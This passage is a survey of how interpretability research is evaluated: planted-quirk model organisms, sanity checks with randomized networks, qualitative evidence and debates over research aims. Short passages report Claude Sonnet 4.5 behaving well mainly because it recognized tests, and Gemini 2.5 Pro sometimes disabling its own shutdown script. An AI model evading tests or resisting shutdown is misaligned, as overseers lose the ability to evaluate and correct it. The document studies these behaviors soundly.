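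Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much such results depend on how researchers plant the behavior. They made 61 small models by planting each of three harmless quirks in seven ways. The quirks were believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian dishes, and bringing up submarines whenever the topic was military. Some models learned from sample conversations, some from documents that mentioned the quirk, and others through direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favor one of two replies. In one version, the researchers worked the quirk into the model's original preference training instead of adding it afterwards, which is probably closer to how unwanted behavior would arise by accident.

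A model that shows its quirk more often might be easier to read, so the researchers adjusted the training until the versions of each quirk appeared at similar rates. They applied four methods: the logit lens, the Jacobian lens, steering, and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The oracles received activations from prompts that don't trigger the quirk, while the other three methods used activations from a general set of prompts and replies.

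The results varied widely among models that behaved almost identically. The version with the quirk in its original preference training was usually among the hardest to interpret with oracles and steering. The ranking of the other training methods changed from one quirk to the next, and sometimes from one base model to the next. Diluting the training data with unrelated text did not consistently make quirks harder to detect with activation oracles: of eight comparisons, results were clearly worse in two, clearly better in two and about the same in four. Shuffling the order of the training data made little difference, so the variation between training methods wasn't just noise.

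Distillation had the largest effect. Szablewski and colleagues trained 96 further models on replies from models that already had a quirk or had instructions to show it. Activation oracles led to the right quirk 16.3% of the time for models that learned from a trained model, compared with 41.1% for models trained directly. When the teacher had learned through preference training, the figure was 5.6%. The drop may occur because the original training texts have an unnatural style that leaves an obvious trace in the activations, which students don't pick up because they learn the quirk from ordinary-looking replies.

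If this is right, some earlier successes measured how well a method detects unusual training rather than how well it finds what a model represents. The study's models have only about a billion weights, and real deception might leave stronger or weaker traces than a taste for Italian food. The study also compared ways of training more than interpretability methods, so we can't tell how often a different training recipe would change which method performs best. Still, the results mean that a score on one kind of planted model shouldn't count for much. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing every method on models trained in many ways, including distilled ones, and matching how often the behavior appears.

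Even a perfect test of this kind would have an answer key only for behavior. Researchers who train a model to prefer Italian dishes know that it has this preference, but not whether it has an internal state that represents Italian food as better, a habit of naming pasta whenever someone mentions dinner, or something else. An oracle that answers "Italian food" gets full credit in all cases.

### New concepts

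A score can show that something is wrong with the concepts researchers are using. The first linear probes on Othello-GPT did badly enough to justify looking further, but the labels "mine" and "yours" didn't come from their error rates. Nanda and colleagues had to think of those labels before a score could confirm that they were better.

Feature absorption has a similar history. Chanin and colleagues noticed exceptions to a dictionary entry that looked reliable, worked out why sparsity would cause them, and only then defined a way to count them. SAEBench adopted this measure the following year, and it helped show what Matryoshka autoencoders do well. No earlier benchmark could have included it, because nobody had described the problem. So benchmarks are mostly unsuited to finding concepts, but researchers can usually use them to test a concept once someone has described it.

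Researchers still have to decide which patterns are worth naming before they can score them. Koch and Peterson say most sciences handle this through what they call organic evaluation. Researchers weigh a finding by several standards, such as simplicity, scope and usefulness, and agreement forms slowly as others build on the work or ignore it. Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn have defended a larger role for qualitative research in interpretability, which would mean relying more on this kind of judgment. The early history of AI is a reason for caution, because confident experts dismissed hidden Markov models for years until a competition proved the experts wrong.

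## Qualitative evidence and how to test it

Qualitative evidence is structure, such as a pattern across many examples, that researchers observe without first reducing it to a single number. In *Reflections on Qualitative Research* (2024), Olah and Jermyn argue that such evidence should guide interpretability at its present stage.

They start by pointing out that interpretability lacks the settled concepts and measurements of the established sciences, where most researchers trained. People in the field still disagree about whether it makes sense to describe a model in terms of features at all.

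A single number is useful for choosing between a few known hypotheses. For example, physicists can use gravitational waves to test general relativity against a rival theory, because the two theories predict different measurements. But researchers can't get a hypothesis nobody has thought of from a number alone. A physicist in the 1800s could have compared every available explanation for the Sun's energy and still missed the right one, because nuclear physics didn't exist yet.

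Summary statistics can also hide structure. In 1973, the statistician Francis Anscombe published four datasets of eleven points each. They have nearly the same means, variances and correlation (about 0.82), but are easy to tell apart when plotted. The first is a loose cloud around a line, and the second is a smooth curve. The third is a perfect line with one stray point, and in the fourth, all but one of the points have the same x-value.

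Olah and Jermyn give an example from their own team, which tried a new sparsity penalty for dictionary learning based on the tanh function. The older penalty is five times as large for a feature at strength 5 as for one at strength 1. The tanh function levels off near 1, giving 0.76 for a strength of 1 and 0.9999 for a strength of 5, so the new penalty comes closer to counting active features. The summary statistics looked promising, but when the team read through the features, they found that the statistics were misleading.

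The essay concludes that qualitative observation should come first and that metrics should be developed from it. It compares defining a metric first and then measuring it carefully to what Richard Feynman called cargo cult science, because careful measurement can't make up for poor construct validity.

In 1997, the historians and philosophers of science Friedrich Steinle and Richard Burian each wrote about research of this kind, which they called "exploratory experimentation", meaning systematic experiments done without a developed theory to guide them. Steinle's examples include Charles Dufay's work on electricity in the 1730s. Dufay electrified many materials by rubbing them, found that resin attracted gold leaf that glass had repelled, and concluded that there were two kinds of electricity. Burian discussed the biologist Jean Brachet, who used stains to locate nucleic acids in cells before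 anyone understood their role in making proteins.

These cases support Olah and Jermyn's view of where new concepts come from. They also set a fairly high standard for qualitative evidence, because Dufay varied the materials until an accident with a single sample could no longer explain the results.

### The signal of structure

In a statistical test, a researcher states a hypothesis and calculates how often chance alone would produce data like those observed. Olah and Jermyn want something similar for patterns that nobody predicted. They use "signal of structure" to mean any structure in an observation that can't come from the measurement or another source. Such structure must reflect the thing under study, even if nobody understands it yet.

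The main example is Robert Hooke's discovery of cells in the 17th century. A flawed lens can cause a flare or a blur, but not the honeycomb of compartments that Hooke saw in cork. His observation would still be convincing even if he had looked at hundreds of uninteresting specimens and never reported them.

They say the same about the curve detectors in the image classifier InceptionV1, units that respond to curves at particular angles. The weights between these units form an orderly pattern, in which each detector excites those with similar orientations and inhibits those with opposite ones. This pattern is far too complex to be noise, though people can argue about what it means.

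This is an argument by elimination, so its strength depends on how complete the list of alternatives is. Complexity rules out noise, but an orderly pattern can also come from the input, the choice of test data, the network's architecture or the method of analysis. The curve detectors are a strong case because the pattern is in the weights, which were random before training and can be examined without an input image. Observations of activations rarely have this advantage.

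### Patterns that come from the input

Olah and Jermyn themselves warn about saliency maps, which mark the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered to a classifier's decision. The simplest maps show the gradient, which is how much a tiny change to each pixel would change the score for a class. Other methods modify the gradient to get a cleaner image, in which the outline of the object often stands out convincingly.

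In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the weights of a classifier trained on photographs with random ones in 17 stages, starting at the output. A map that explained the network's decisions should have changed completely. Plain gradient maps did change, but maps from guided backpropagation, a method that discards negative gradients, stayed the same throughout.

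In a second test, they trained networks on shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorize. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, even though its shape was now unrelated to its label. An edge detector, which doesn't use a network, produced very similar images.

Some other methods multiply the gradient by the pixel's value, so the image's own shapes can appear in the map. Suppose the background pixels are 0 and the digit's pixels are 1. If a random network has gradients of 0.7 and −0.4 at two background pixels and −0.6 and 0.5 at two digit pixels, the products are 0, 0, −0.6 and 0.5. The digit stands out even though the gradients are random. In the experiment with photographs, maps of this type still showed the shape of a bird after several stages of randomization. When Adebayo and colleagues ranked the pixels by importance and ignored the sign, the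 ranking also stayed similar to the original. When they included the sign, the correlation with the original fell to zero almost at once. A numerical comparison could therefore reveal a change that people would have missed by eye, but only if it included the sign.

The control can also mislead, because maps from a trained and an untrained network may look alike when a picture contains only one object to highlight. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes tests on pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label. In these tests, guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant object for the trained network and produced different maps for a random one, so its earlier failure depended partly on the task.

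With language models, the choice of test sentences can create a pattern. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) looked for the sentences that most strongly activate individual neurons in BERT, an early language model from Google. For neuron 221 in the last layer, the top sentences from Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia passages began with dates and described events. Those from novels were about characters taking a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of a briefcase or pocket. Each list would seem to justify a label for the neuron, but the three labels would have nothing in common.

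To find out how easily people see such patterns, the researchers judged sets of ten sentences without knowing which sets were drawn at random. Other sets contained the top sentences for random directions in activation space.

| Source of the ten sentences | Both annotators found a pattern | Only one did |
|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 80% | 8% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 82% | 18% |
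| Random sentences | 14% | 38% |

The low figure for random sentences means the annotators weren't just seeing patterns everywhere. But random directions did as well as neurons, so a clear pattern is no reason to think a neuron is a unit of representation.

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion mainly to how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences have similar activations, so the ten sentences farthest along any direction are likely to be neighbors and share a topic. Each collection of text also occupies its own region of activation space, so the neighbors change with the collection.

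A better sign of a real concept is a trend over the whole range of a neuron's activation. In the Quora questions, for example, the word "quick" became steadily rarer as neuron 275 became more active. Of the neuron-word pairs the researchers checked, 27% had a steady trend in the novels and 23% in the Wikipedia passages, but only 7.4% had one in both. We would expect about 6% if the trends in the two collections were unrelated, so most trends seem to be specific to one kind of text.

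### Patterns in untrained language models

Researchers also judge the features of sparse autoencoders by reading the texts that activate them, which can lead to similar mistakes. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) used several controls in their study of autoencoders on random networks, now titled *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. In one, they replaced all the weights of Pythia language models with random numbers that had the same average and spread as the originals. In another, they kept the trained embeddings and randomized the rest. In a third, they kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random embedding every time it appeared, so that a token could not be identified by its embedding.

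Explanation scores for the random networks came close to those for trained networks mainly in the larger models. The scores were close to chance when word identities were not stable.

Simple algebra shows how a random layer can preserve the distinctions between words. Suppose a token's vector is *x* = *Dz*, where the columns of *D* are the directions of its features and *z* lists their strengths. A random matrix *W* turns it into

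*Wx* = (*WD*)*z*

The directions differ, but the same few features are active at the same strengths. An autoencoder could therefore find a readable feature for "cabinet" in a network that has learned nothing about cabinets. Real networks also contain nonlinear functions, but in small simulations by Heap and colleagues, random layers with these functions seemed to preserve this structure or even make it sparser.

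The features did differ in how abstract they were. Heap and colleagues had noticed that many features respond to just one token, so they measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens, using the entropy

*H* = −(*p*₁ log *p*₁ + *p*₂ log *p*₂ + …)

where each *p* is one token's share of the feature's total activation. With logarithms to base 2, *H* is 0 for a feature that responds to a single token and 3 for one that responds equally to eight. In trained models it rose from layer to layer, but in random ones it stayed low. The researchers therefore don't conclude that autoencoders find nothing of interest in trained models. Their study is also a good example of what Olah and Jermyn recommend, since reading the features suggested a better number.

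*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* randomized part of the autoencoder instead of the language model. When the weights that determine when each feature is active were fixed at random values, about 30% of the features still had descriptions that classified texts with more than 70% accuracy. Another version kept its directions close to their random starting points, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. Its descriptions were 88% accurate, compared with 90% for an ordinary autoencoder, and its features included one for words that express kindness.

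The comparison with this second version is weaker than it looks. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a cosine of 0.6 to a learned direction at right angles to that starting point, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two unrelated directions in the language model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02, so these directions could learn a great deal. Completely fixed directions are a cleaner control, and ordinary training clearly beat them, explaining 85% of the variance in one design compared with 58%.

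*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a general test based on random networks. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found places in its brain that seemed to respond. They had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. If chance produces a positive result 5% of the time, 1,000 tests will produce about 50 false positives.

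In the proposed test, researchers repeat their whole analysis on *B* randomized versions of a network and count the number *k* that score at least as well as the real one. The *p*-value is then

*p* = (1 + *k*) / (*B* + 1)

With 100 randomized versions, the lowest possible p-value is about 0.01. In a test on BERT, probes could tell positive from negative film reviews better than chance at every layer, but they were not significantly better than probes on random networks at any layer. For parts of speech, probes were significantly better only at the middle layers. The other layers still contain part-of-speech information, but so do random layers, because they preserve a word's identity, which is a good guide to its part of speech.

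The same approach clarifies the evidence that language models contain a map of the world. In Pythia-160M, a linear probe could predict the coordinates of places from the trained embeddings alone, with an *R*² of about 0.45. Adding random layers on top of these embeddings lowered *R*² to about 0.38, while the trained layers raised it slightly, and the last trained layers did clearly better than random ones. So in this small model, much of the map is present before the first layer. The model still learned it, since training also sets the embeddings, but this result is a reason not to credit the whole map to later layers.

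### Real patterns in a known machine

A pattern can mislead even when it really comes from the system under study. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, the Apple I's processor, which engineers understand completely. They simulated the chip and recorded all 3,510 of its transistors while it started three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

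The researchers disabled one transistor at a time, much as neuroscientists study brain damage. Losing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and losing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. The remaining 385 mattered for only some of the games. Transistors carry out simple operations, such as part of an addition, that aren't specific to any game, so calling one of them a "Donkey Kong transistor" would be wrong.

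Other methods produced similar results. Some transistors closely tracked the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen without directly helping to set it. Regions of the chip had rhythms like those in brains, but these were by-products of the computation. When Jonas and Kording reduced all the chip's activity to six patterns, some matched the clock and the signal for reading or writing memory. These matches were correct, but they didn't explain how the chip processes information. A good explanation would describe how the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it and carries it out, and how small circuits perform each step.

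Much of this structure is neither noise nor a measurement artifact, so it meets the definition of a signal of structure. A comparison with a randomly wired chip wouldn't reveal the problem, because the error is in the interpretation. This case is consistent with Olah and Jermyn's claim, which is only that such a signal shows something is there. But it also illustrates that knowing something is there may reveal little about how a system works.

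Jonas and Kording acknowledge that brains differ from processors and that they tested a naive use of these methods. They suggest that disabling transistors would have been more informative if they had made the chip repeat a single operation. Interpretability researchers can do something like this by writing prompts that differ in only one respect, so they are in a better position than readers of the study might assume.

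The study mainly recommends testing methods on systems that people already understand. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* includes such a test, using artificial activations made from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. When all the features were equally common, three of the four autoencoder designs explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features; one of them found only 3. The fourth design, TopK, found 99.9% of the features, but only 43% when some were much rarer than others, as we would expect in real text.

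### Checking a striking pattern

These cases suggest some working rules, the most general of which is to repeat the analysis with the supposed source of the pattern removed. Researchers can randomize the weights to test a claim about what a network learned, or keep the trained embeddings and randomize only the layers to test a claim about what the layers add. They need to compare neurons with random directions to test whether neurons are special, and to use several kinds of text to test a claim about what a neuron means.

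The person judging the pattern should also not know which condition an example came from or which hypothesis is being tested. Someone who expects a feature to represent deception can probably find deception in its top examples. This expectation matters less if they have to sort those examples from random ones or choose between several possible labels.

Agreement between methods is better evidence when the methods are unlikely to share an error. A probe and an autoencoder might both find "cabinet" in a random network, because both use activations that preserve the identity of the word. The evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks the length of a line is more varied. It includes average activations, the way attention heads compare the count with the line width, and edits that changed where lines ended. Separate errors in all of these would be unlikely to produce the same curve. Testing on other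 models is also a useful check, as the mixed results of the Jacobian lens on Qwen showed.

Finally, researchers should write down a prediction before they look at new data. Someone who had labeled neuron 221 "the meaning of songs" could have predicted that its top sentences from Wikipedia would also be about songs. One of the three that Bolukbasi and colleagues quote is about the rock band Queen signing a recording contract. Without a precise prediction, a researcher could easily count that sentence as support for the label.

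Predictions are most useful where rival explanations disagree. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the example of a network that copies its input, 0 or 1, to two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either is 1. An explanation that mentions only A and one that mentions only B both predict every output correctly. But if a researcher sets A to 1 while the input is 0, the network outputs 1, while the explanation that mentions only B predicts 0.

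These rules are for testing hypotheses and would be too strict for finding them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work from its statistical requirements. Dufay, for example, didn't need a *p*-value to suggest that there were two kinds of electricity. But the observations that suggest a hypothesis can't also serve as an independent test of it.

### Numbers as controls and as goals

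Most of these checks use numbers, but researchers don't change their methods to improve those numbers, as they would with a leaderboard score. For example, Bolukbasi and colleagues reported that people found patterns in 14% of random sets. This figure was a control that helped them decide whether the patterns in the top sentences could be imaginary, and nobody had a reason to make it higher or lower.

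Researchers can use the same explanation scores as a control, when comparing trained networks with random ones, or as a goal, when choosing the best autoencoder. Optimizing for a score can raise it without improving the property of interest, as feature absorption illustrates. A control is less vulnerable to this problem because it only has to distinguish between particular explanations in a particular study.

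*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* recommends comparing new designs with partly random ones, and treats a large advantage over them as evidence that a design has learned real features. If reviewers began to require such an advantage, the easiest way to get one might be to choose a weak baseline. Researchers would still have to explain why their baseline is the right one for their claim.

### Falsifiability, reproducibility and predictability

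Lee and colleagues propose judging interpretability by three general scientific standards. A claim is falsifiable if some test or intervention could show it is wrong. It is reproducible if researchers find the same mechanism in repeated runs and the interpretation still holds for new kinds of input. It is predictive if researchers can use it to correctly predict what the model will do in untested conditions.

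One example is a model that translates "the doctor" into Spanish as the masculine "el doctor". Suppose every doctor in its training data is a man and every man is a doctor, and researchers find a neuron that makes the model choose "el". The neuron could represent doctors, which would suggest that the model is biased, or it could represent men. Both readings fit the training data equally well, but they lead to different predictions about a female doctor or a male nurse.

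Lee and colleagues rate four families of methods by these standards:

| Method | Falsifiability | Reproducibility | Predictability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention | No | No | No |
| Probing | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

A concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts that experts have chosen, such as signs of arthritis in an X-ray, and then bases its answer on them. Experts can correct a predicted concept and check whether the answer improves, but the concepts often don't transfer to other tasks. Attention visualizations show which tokens a model's attention heads weight most heavily. They can help researchers develop intuitions, but they often don't lead to a testable claim.

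The table is a useful rough guide, but it rates methods, and the standards apply more naturally to claims. "Neuron 221 represents the meaning of songs" is a falsifiable claim whatever method suggested it, and the Wikipedia sentences are strong evidence against it. The "no" for the reproducibility of sparse autoencoders also seems too harsh, because about half of the features in GPT-2 dictionaries reappeared in nearly every run.

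Reproducibility is also easy to achieve for the wrong reasons. Guided backpropagation gave the same map of a bird even after all the network's trained weights were replaced with random ones. Lee and colleagues accept that falsifiability and reproducibility aren't sufficient, so they also rely on prediction. But a prediction is only informative if it would probably fail without the supposed mechanism. Someone could predict that guided backpropagation will outline the next bird too, but that would probably happen even in a network with random weights.

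## Whether understanding has to prove itself through prediction or control

It is possible to predict a model's output correctly without understanding the model. A second copy of Gemma predicts the first one perfectly, because both compute the same probabilities for any prompt. Someone with only the copy would know in advance that the model completes the Dallas prompt with "Austin", but they wouldn't know why, and the prediction wouldn't give them a way to change the answer.

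People can also explain something without being able to predict or control it in detail. Geologists explain an earthquake by the strain that built up along a fault, although they can neither predict when the next one will happen nor prevent it. Their explanation is still testable. It implies, for example, that earthquakes should be concentrated along faults.

Researchers often control language models without being able to explain them. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 essay from Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind, gives an example from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behavior (behavior that conflicts with its developers' intentions) had fallen to 0%, mainly because the model had become better at recognizing tests and behaving well in them. Anthropic's researchers computed a steering vector for this recognition from a single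 pair of contrasting prompts. When they subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8%. According to the essay, they did this with a highly incomplete understanding of what was happening in the model.

The 8% is harder to interpret without a fuller understanding of what the vector represents. If the vector also contained concepts related to misbehavior, subtracting it might have caused some of the behavior it seemed to reveal. Nanda's team doubts this happened but thinks it is important to check, which requires learning more about the vector.

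### What counts as an explanation

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) proposes four conditions for explanations in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally. An explanation must be about the network itself, not the software system around it, which may include search tools or several models. It must also refer to things that really exist in the network, give the causes step by step without gaps, and be falsifiable.

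They also distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviorally faithful if it leads to the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's activations. Suppose a network adds the whole numbers from 1 to *n* by keeping a running total, so that for *n* = 4 it computes 1, 3, 6 and 10. The formula *n*(*n* + 1)/2 gives the right output for every *n*, but it multiplies 4 by 5 to get 20 and then halves it, and the network never computes 20. An intervention would reveal the difference. Changing the running total from 6 to 7 would make the network answer 11, but the formula has no running total to change.

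Explanatory faithfulness can't be the only standard. To test it, researchers need a rule for matching the steps of an explanation to activations, and Sutter and colleagues proved that a flexible enough rule can make almost any algorithm match. An explanation can also match every activation exactly and still explain very little, as the copy of Gemma does.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi deal with cases like the copy by requiring an explanation to compress what it explains, an idea they connect with the philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld. For instance, a formula and a pendulum's starting conditions can replace a long list of the pendulum's positions. Compression isn't enough by itself, since a zip file is shorter than the original but no easier to understand. People also have to be able to grasp the explanation. The philosophers Michael Strevens and Kareem Khalifa, whom Ayonrinde and Jaburi also cite, hold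 that someone understands a phenomenon when they grasp an accurate explanation of it.

Henk de Regt connects understanding with a kind of prediction. He holds that scientists find a theory intelligible when they can recognize its typical consequences without exact calculation. Someone who knows that Gemma goes from Dallas to Texas to Austin can tell, without doing the matrix multiplications, that replacing Texas with California should lead to Sacramento. The copy makes more exact predictions, but only by running the whole calculation.

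If understanding depends on what people can grasp, the best explanation depends partly on who needs it and why, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept. A rough explanation may be enough for steering a model, but guaranteeing that the model is safe would require a precise one. They add that every explanation relies on some theory. Even sparse autoencoders, which learn features from data, rely on the assumption that features are sparse and linear.

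This doesn't settle how to choose between two explanations that both fit the activations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a companion paper, draws on several philosophical accounts of the qualities that make one theory better than another, which it calls explanatory virtues. It compares four methods, including sparse autoencoders and causal analysis of circuits, and concludes that current methods often neglect simplicity, unification (explaining several observations together) and general laws. These virtues give a reason to value the research on curves. The idea that a model stores an ordered quantity as a position on a curve covers both weekdays in Mistral 7B and line lengths in Claude 3.5 Haiku, while a dictionary with separate entries for each curve would miss what the two cases have in common.

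### Whether human words are enough

People can understand an explanation only if it uses concepts they have or can learn. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that researchers will need new words for such explanations. Their premise is that people and machines divide up the world differently, so some of a machine's concepts have no human counterpart. In 2016, for example, the Go program AlphaGo surprised experts with its 37th move in a game it won against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Hewitt and his colleagues suggest that the program recognized a general pattern in the position that human players had never thought of.

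A familiar word can also mislead when it seems to fit. OpenAI researchers found a "sentiment neuron" whose activation tracked fairly well whether a text was positive or negative. Hewitt and colleagues would give the neuron's concept a new name, as a reminder that it probably differs from human ideas of sentiment in unknown ways. The "desperate" vector in Claude Sonnet 4.5 is similar, because it also became active when the model was running out of tokens.

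Hewitt and colleagues grant that existing words may be able to describe any new concept, but say that the descriptions could be long and hard to combine with other ideas, as if we had to describe a house every time we wanted to mention one. This concession weakens the claim in their title, because it implies that the existing vocabulary is inconvenient rather than insufficient. The labels that worked for Othello-GPT, "mine" and "yours", were ordinary words.

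Lisa Schut and colleagues extracted concepts from the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to four grandmasters, all of whom had won world championship titles. So people can learn at least some concepts that a machine discovered first. But the researchers were looking for concepts they could teach, so we can infer little from their success about how many others no one could learn. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call such unlearnable concepts alien. Their "Principle of Explanatory Optimism" holds, in its weak form, that people can understand most of what is important in an intelligent system's behavior. They think interpretability depends on this principle but offer no arguments that it is true.

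Researchers can also test new words on models directly. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, added a new word to the vocabulary of Gemma-3-4B and trained only its embedding, so that asking for an answer described by that word produced a single sentence. They then asked the model for synonyms, and one of its suggestions was "lack", which doesn't mean "brief" to people. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" reduced its average reply from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request also controlled the length of replies from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had never been trained on the new word, reducing the median from 37 sentences to 4.

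Most of what the new words did could be put into ordinary language. Across seven properties, such as flattery and short answers, the new words closed an average of 92% of the gap between the model's usual replies and the training examples. Replacing the words with the model's own longer descriptions of them closed 83%. This doesn't refute the vocabulary argument, because the researchers chose properties they could already name. A harder test would start from a concept that the model uses and people don't. The Jacobian lens couldn't supply one directly, since it describes activations with words the model already has.

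### The case for usefulness

A description can be easy to understand and still be wrong, so researchers need a way to check it. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* notes that there is no list of true features to compare a dictionary against, so one response is to test whether the dictionary is useful for other tasks.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported such a test in March 2025. They trained probes on Gemma 2 to recognize prompts in which a user wanted to do harm. They then tested the probes on unfamiliar prompts, including new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) and harmless requests that contained harmful text, such as a request to repeat the text in capital letters. The researchers expected probes that used only a few dictionary entries to do well on these prompts, because such probes should be less likely to rely on accidental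 differences in the training data.

The opposite happened. An ordinary linear probe scored 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. This score is the probability that the probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing would give 0.5. A probe that used a single dictionary entry couldn't fit the training data. Probes that used about 20 entries fit it and did almost perfectly on new prompts of familiar kinds, but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Even a linear probe did worse when trained on the autoencoder's reconstructions, which suggests that the reconstructions had lost relevant information.

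The dictionary did help the researchers find a flaw in their data. One of the entries that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks, and they realized that only their harmless examples contained questions. They corrected this before the final comparison, and the correction probably helped the linear probe too. However, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simpler methods could identify such accidental patterns about as well.

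The failure is hard to interpret as evidence about the model's representations. The model may not represent "harmful intent" as a single concept, in which case even a perfect dictionary might have no entry for it. Or the concept may be there and the autoencoder missed it. In hindsight, Smith and colleagues became unsure whether even an ideal autoencoder should have beaten the linear probe. Their doubt undermines the premise that a method that finds real structure should also outperform others on practical tasks.

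The premise is more plausible for many tasks together. Suppose that methods that find a model's real concepts beat simple baselines on 40% of tasks, and other methods do so on 10%. Someone who starts out undecided should lower their confidence that a method finds real concepts from 50% to 40% after one failure, since 0.6/(0.6 + 0.9) = 0.4, and to about 12% after five independent failures. These percentages are invented, and real tasks aren't fully independent, but Smith and colleagues reasoned similarly. They said their own result wouldn't have been enough to make them change direction, and they moved away from autoencoder research because other teams had also had disappointing results.

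Nanda's team drew a general lesson from this in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. They felt that months of reducing reconstruction error had taught them little about whether dictionaries worked, and that they had learned far more from what they call proxy tasks, which are objective tests on today's models that track progress toward a larger goal. A proxy task might be finding the hidden objective of a specially trained model, or simply predicting what an intervention will do.

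The essay recommends trying the simplest methods first. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, even when the instructions asked it to allow the shutdown. The team read the model's written reasoning and found that it was confused because it couldn't both finish its math problems and let itself be shut down. When they made clear that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied. The team had explained, predicted and controlled the behavior without examining any activations. By Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition, this isn't a mechanistic explanation, and it doesn't establish what the model represented internally. It was still the right kind of answer to the team's question of whether the model was really resisting shutdown.

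Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, defend a broader version of the same standard. They call research actionable if its insights guide decisions outside interpretability, for example to improve a medical diagnosis or teach chess players new ideas. They want researchers to state precisely what others could do with a finding and then test whether it works. They also object to comparing interpretability methods only with each other, which they call "grading on a curve". They think a new way of steering a model, for instance, should also be compared with prompting and fine-tuning.

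Both proposals allow exploratory work. Orgad and colleagues mention a 2021 paper that described feed-forward blocks as a kind of memory. It recommended no specific action but helped inspire later methods for editing the facts a model has learned. Nanda's team suggests exploring freely for a limited time, ideally about two weeks, and then looking for a task that could confirm any findings.

### The case for curiosity

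The computer scientist David Bau answered Nanda's team in *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025) with a story about glassmaking. In his telling, the craftsmen of Murano, near Venice, were making lenses for spectacles by 1600, which was pragmatic and very valuable work. Galileo then used Murano glass to improve the spyglass from about three-fold to twenty-fold magnification, and the Venetian senate doubled his salary because the instrument could spot distant ships. Galileo also pointed it at the sky, where it had no such use, and discovered the moons of Jupiter.

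Bau originally described this as simple curiosity. A commenter named Davi objected that Galileo had long been thinking about the great scientific questions of the time and hoped the telescope would help answer them. Bau agreed and revised the text to explain Galileo's interest in Copernicus's theory that the Earth goes around the Sun.

Galileo's observations of Jupiter's moons could help settle whether everything in the heavens circled the Earth. If it did, Jupiter shouldn't have had moons of its own. He didn't need a practical use for the moons to ask that question. Similarly, a researcher can ask whether a language model has a coherent map of the world, and observations could help settle it, even if the answer wouldn't improve a chatbot.

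Galileo's story is weaker evidence about how much exploration a field should do. We remember him because his observations succeeded, and a fair estimate would also count the people who followed their curiosity and found nothing. Nanda's team acknowledges that the most important insights may come from undirected research. They claim that too many interpretability researchers already prefer it, but admit that this is hard to judge.

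The essay also contains an example that supports Bau's view. Researchers working with Jack Lindsey of Anthropic spent a month or two on the vague question of what a chatbot's "assistant" character is. They found a direction in activation space that seemed to correspond to it, and only then ran practical tests, such as whether strengthening the direction makes a model harder to jailbreak. Nanda's team accepts that the project might have failed if it had begun with such tests. A strict two-week limit might also have ended it.

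### The case for full understanding

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher writing in a personal capacity, defends the more specific goal of completely understanding how neural networks work. Gao compares testing a model from the outside to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. A proper debugger shows much more of what the program is doing and often reveals several wrong assumptions at once.

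Gao also argues that if researchers know why a safety method works, they have a better chance of knowing when it will stop working on future systems. For example, unless they can explain the effect of the vector that Anthropic subtracted from Sonnet 4.5, they have little reason to expect the same procedure to work on a very different model.

Gao wants progress to be tested. One proposed test replaces a model's activations with values predicted from a written explanation and checks whether the model still performs as well. Another removes everything outside a proposed circuit. Every method currently scores zero on the strictest versions of these tests, so researchers have to use weaker ones and gradually make them harder.

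There has been progress by these standards. The GPT-2 circuit for the sentence about Mary and John had 1,664 channels, 64 in each of its 26 attention heads. Gao's team can explain behaviors of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But they did this by training new models designed to have simple circuits, and other parts of those models are much harder to interpret. No one has yet shown that the approach can explain models people actually use.

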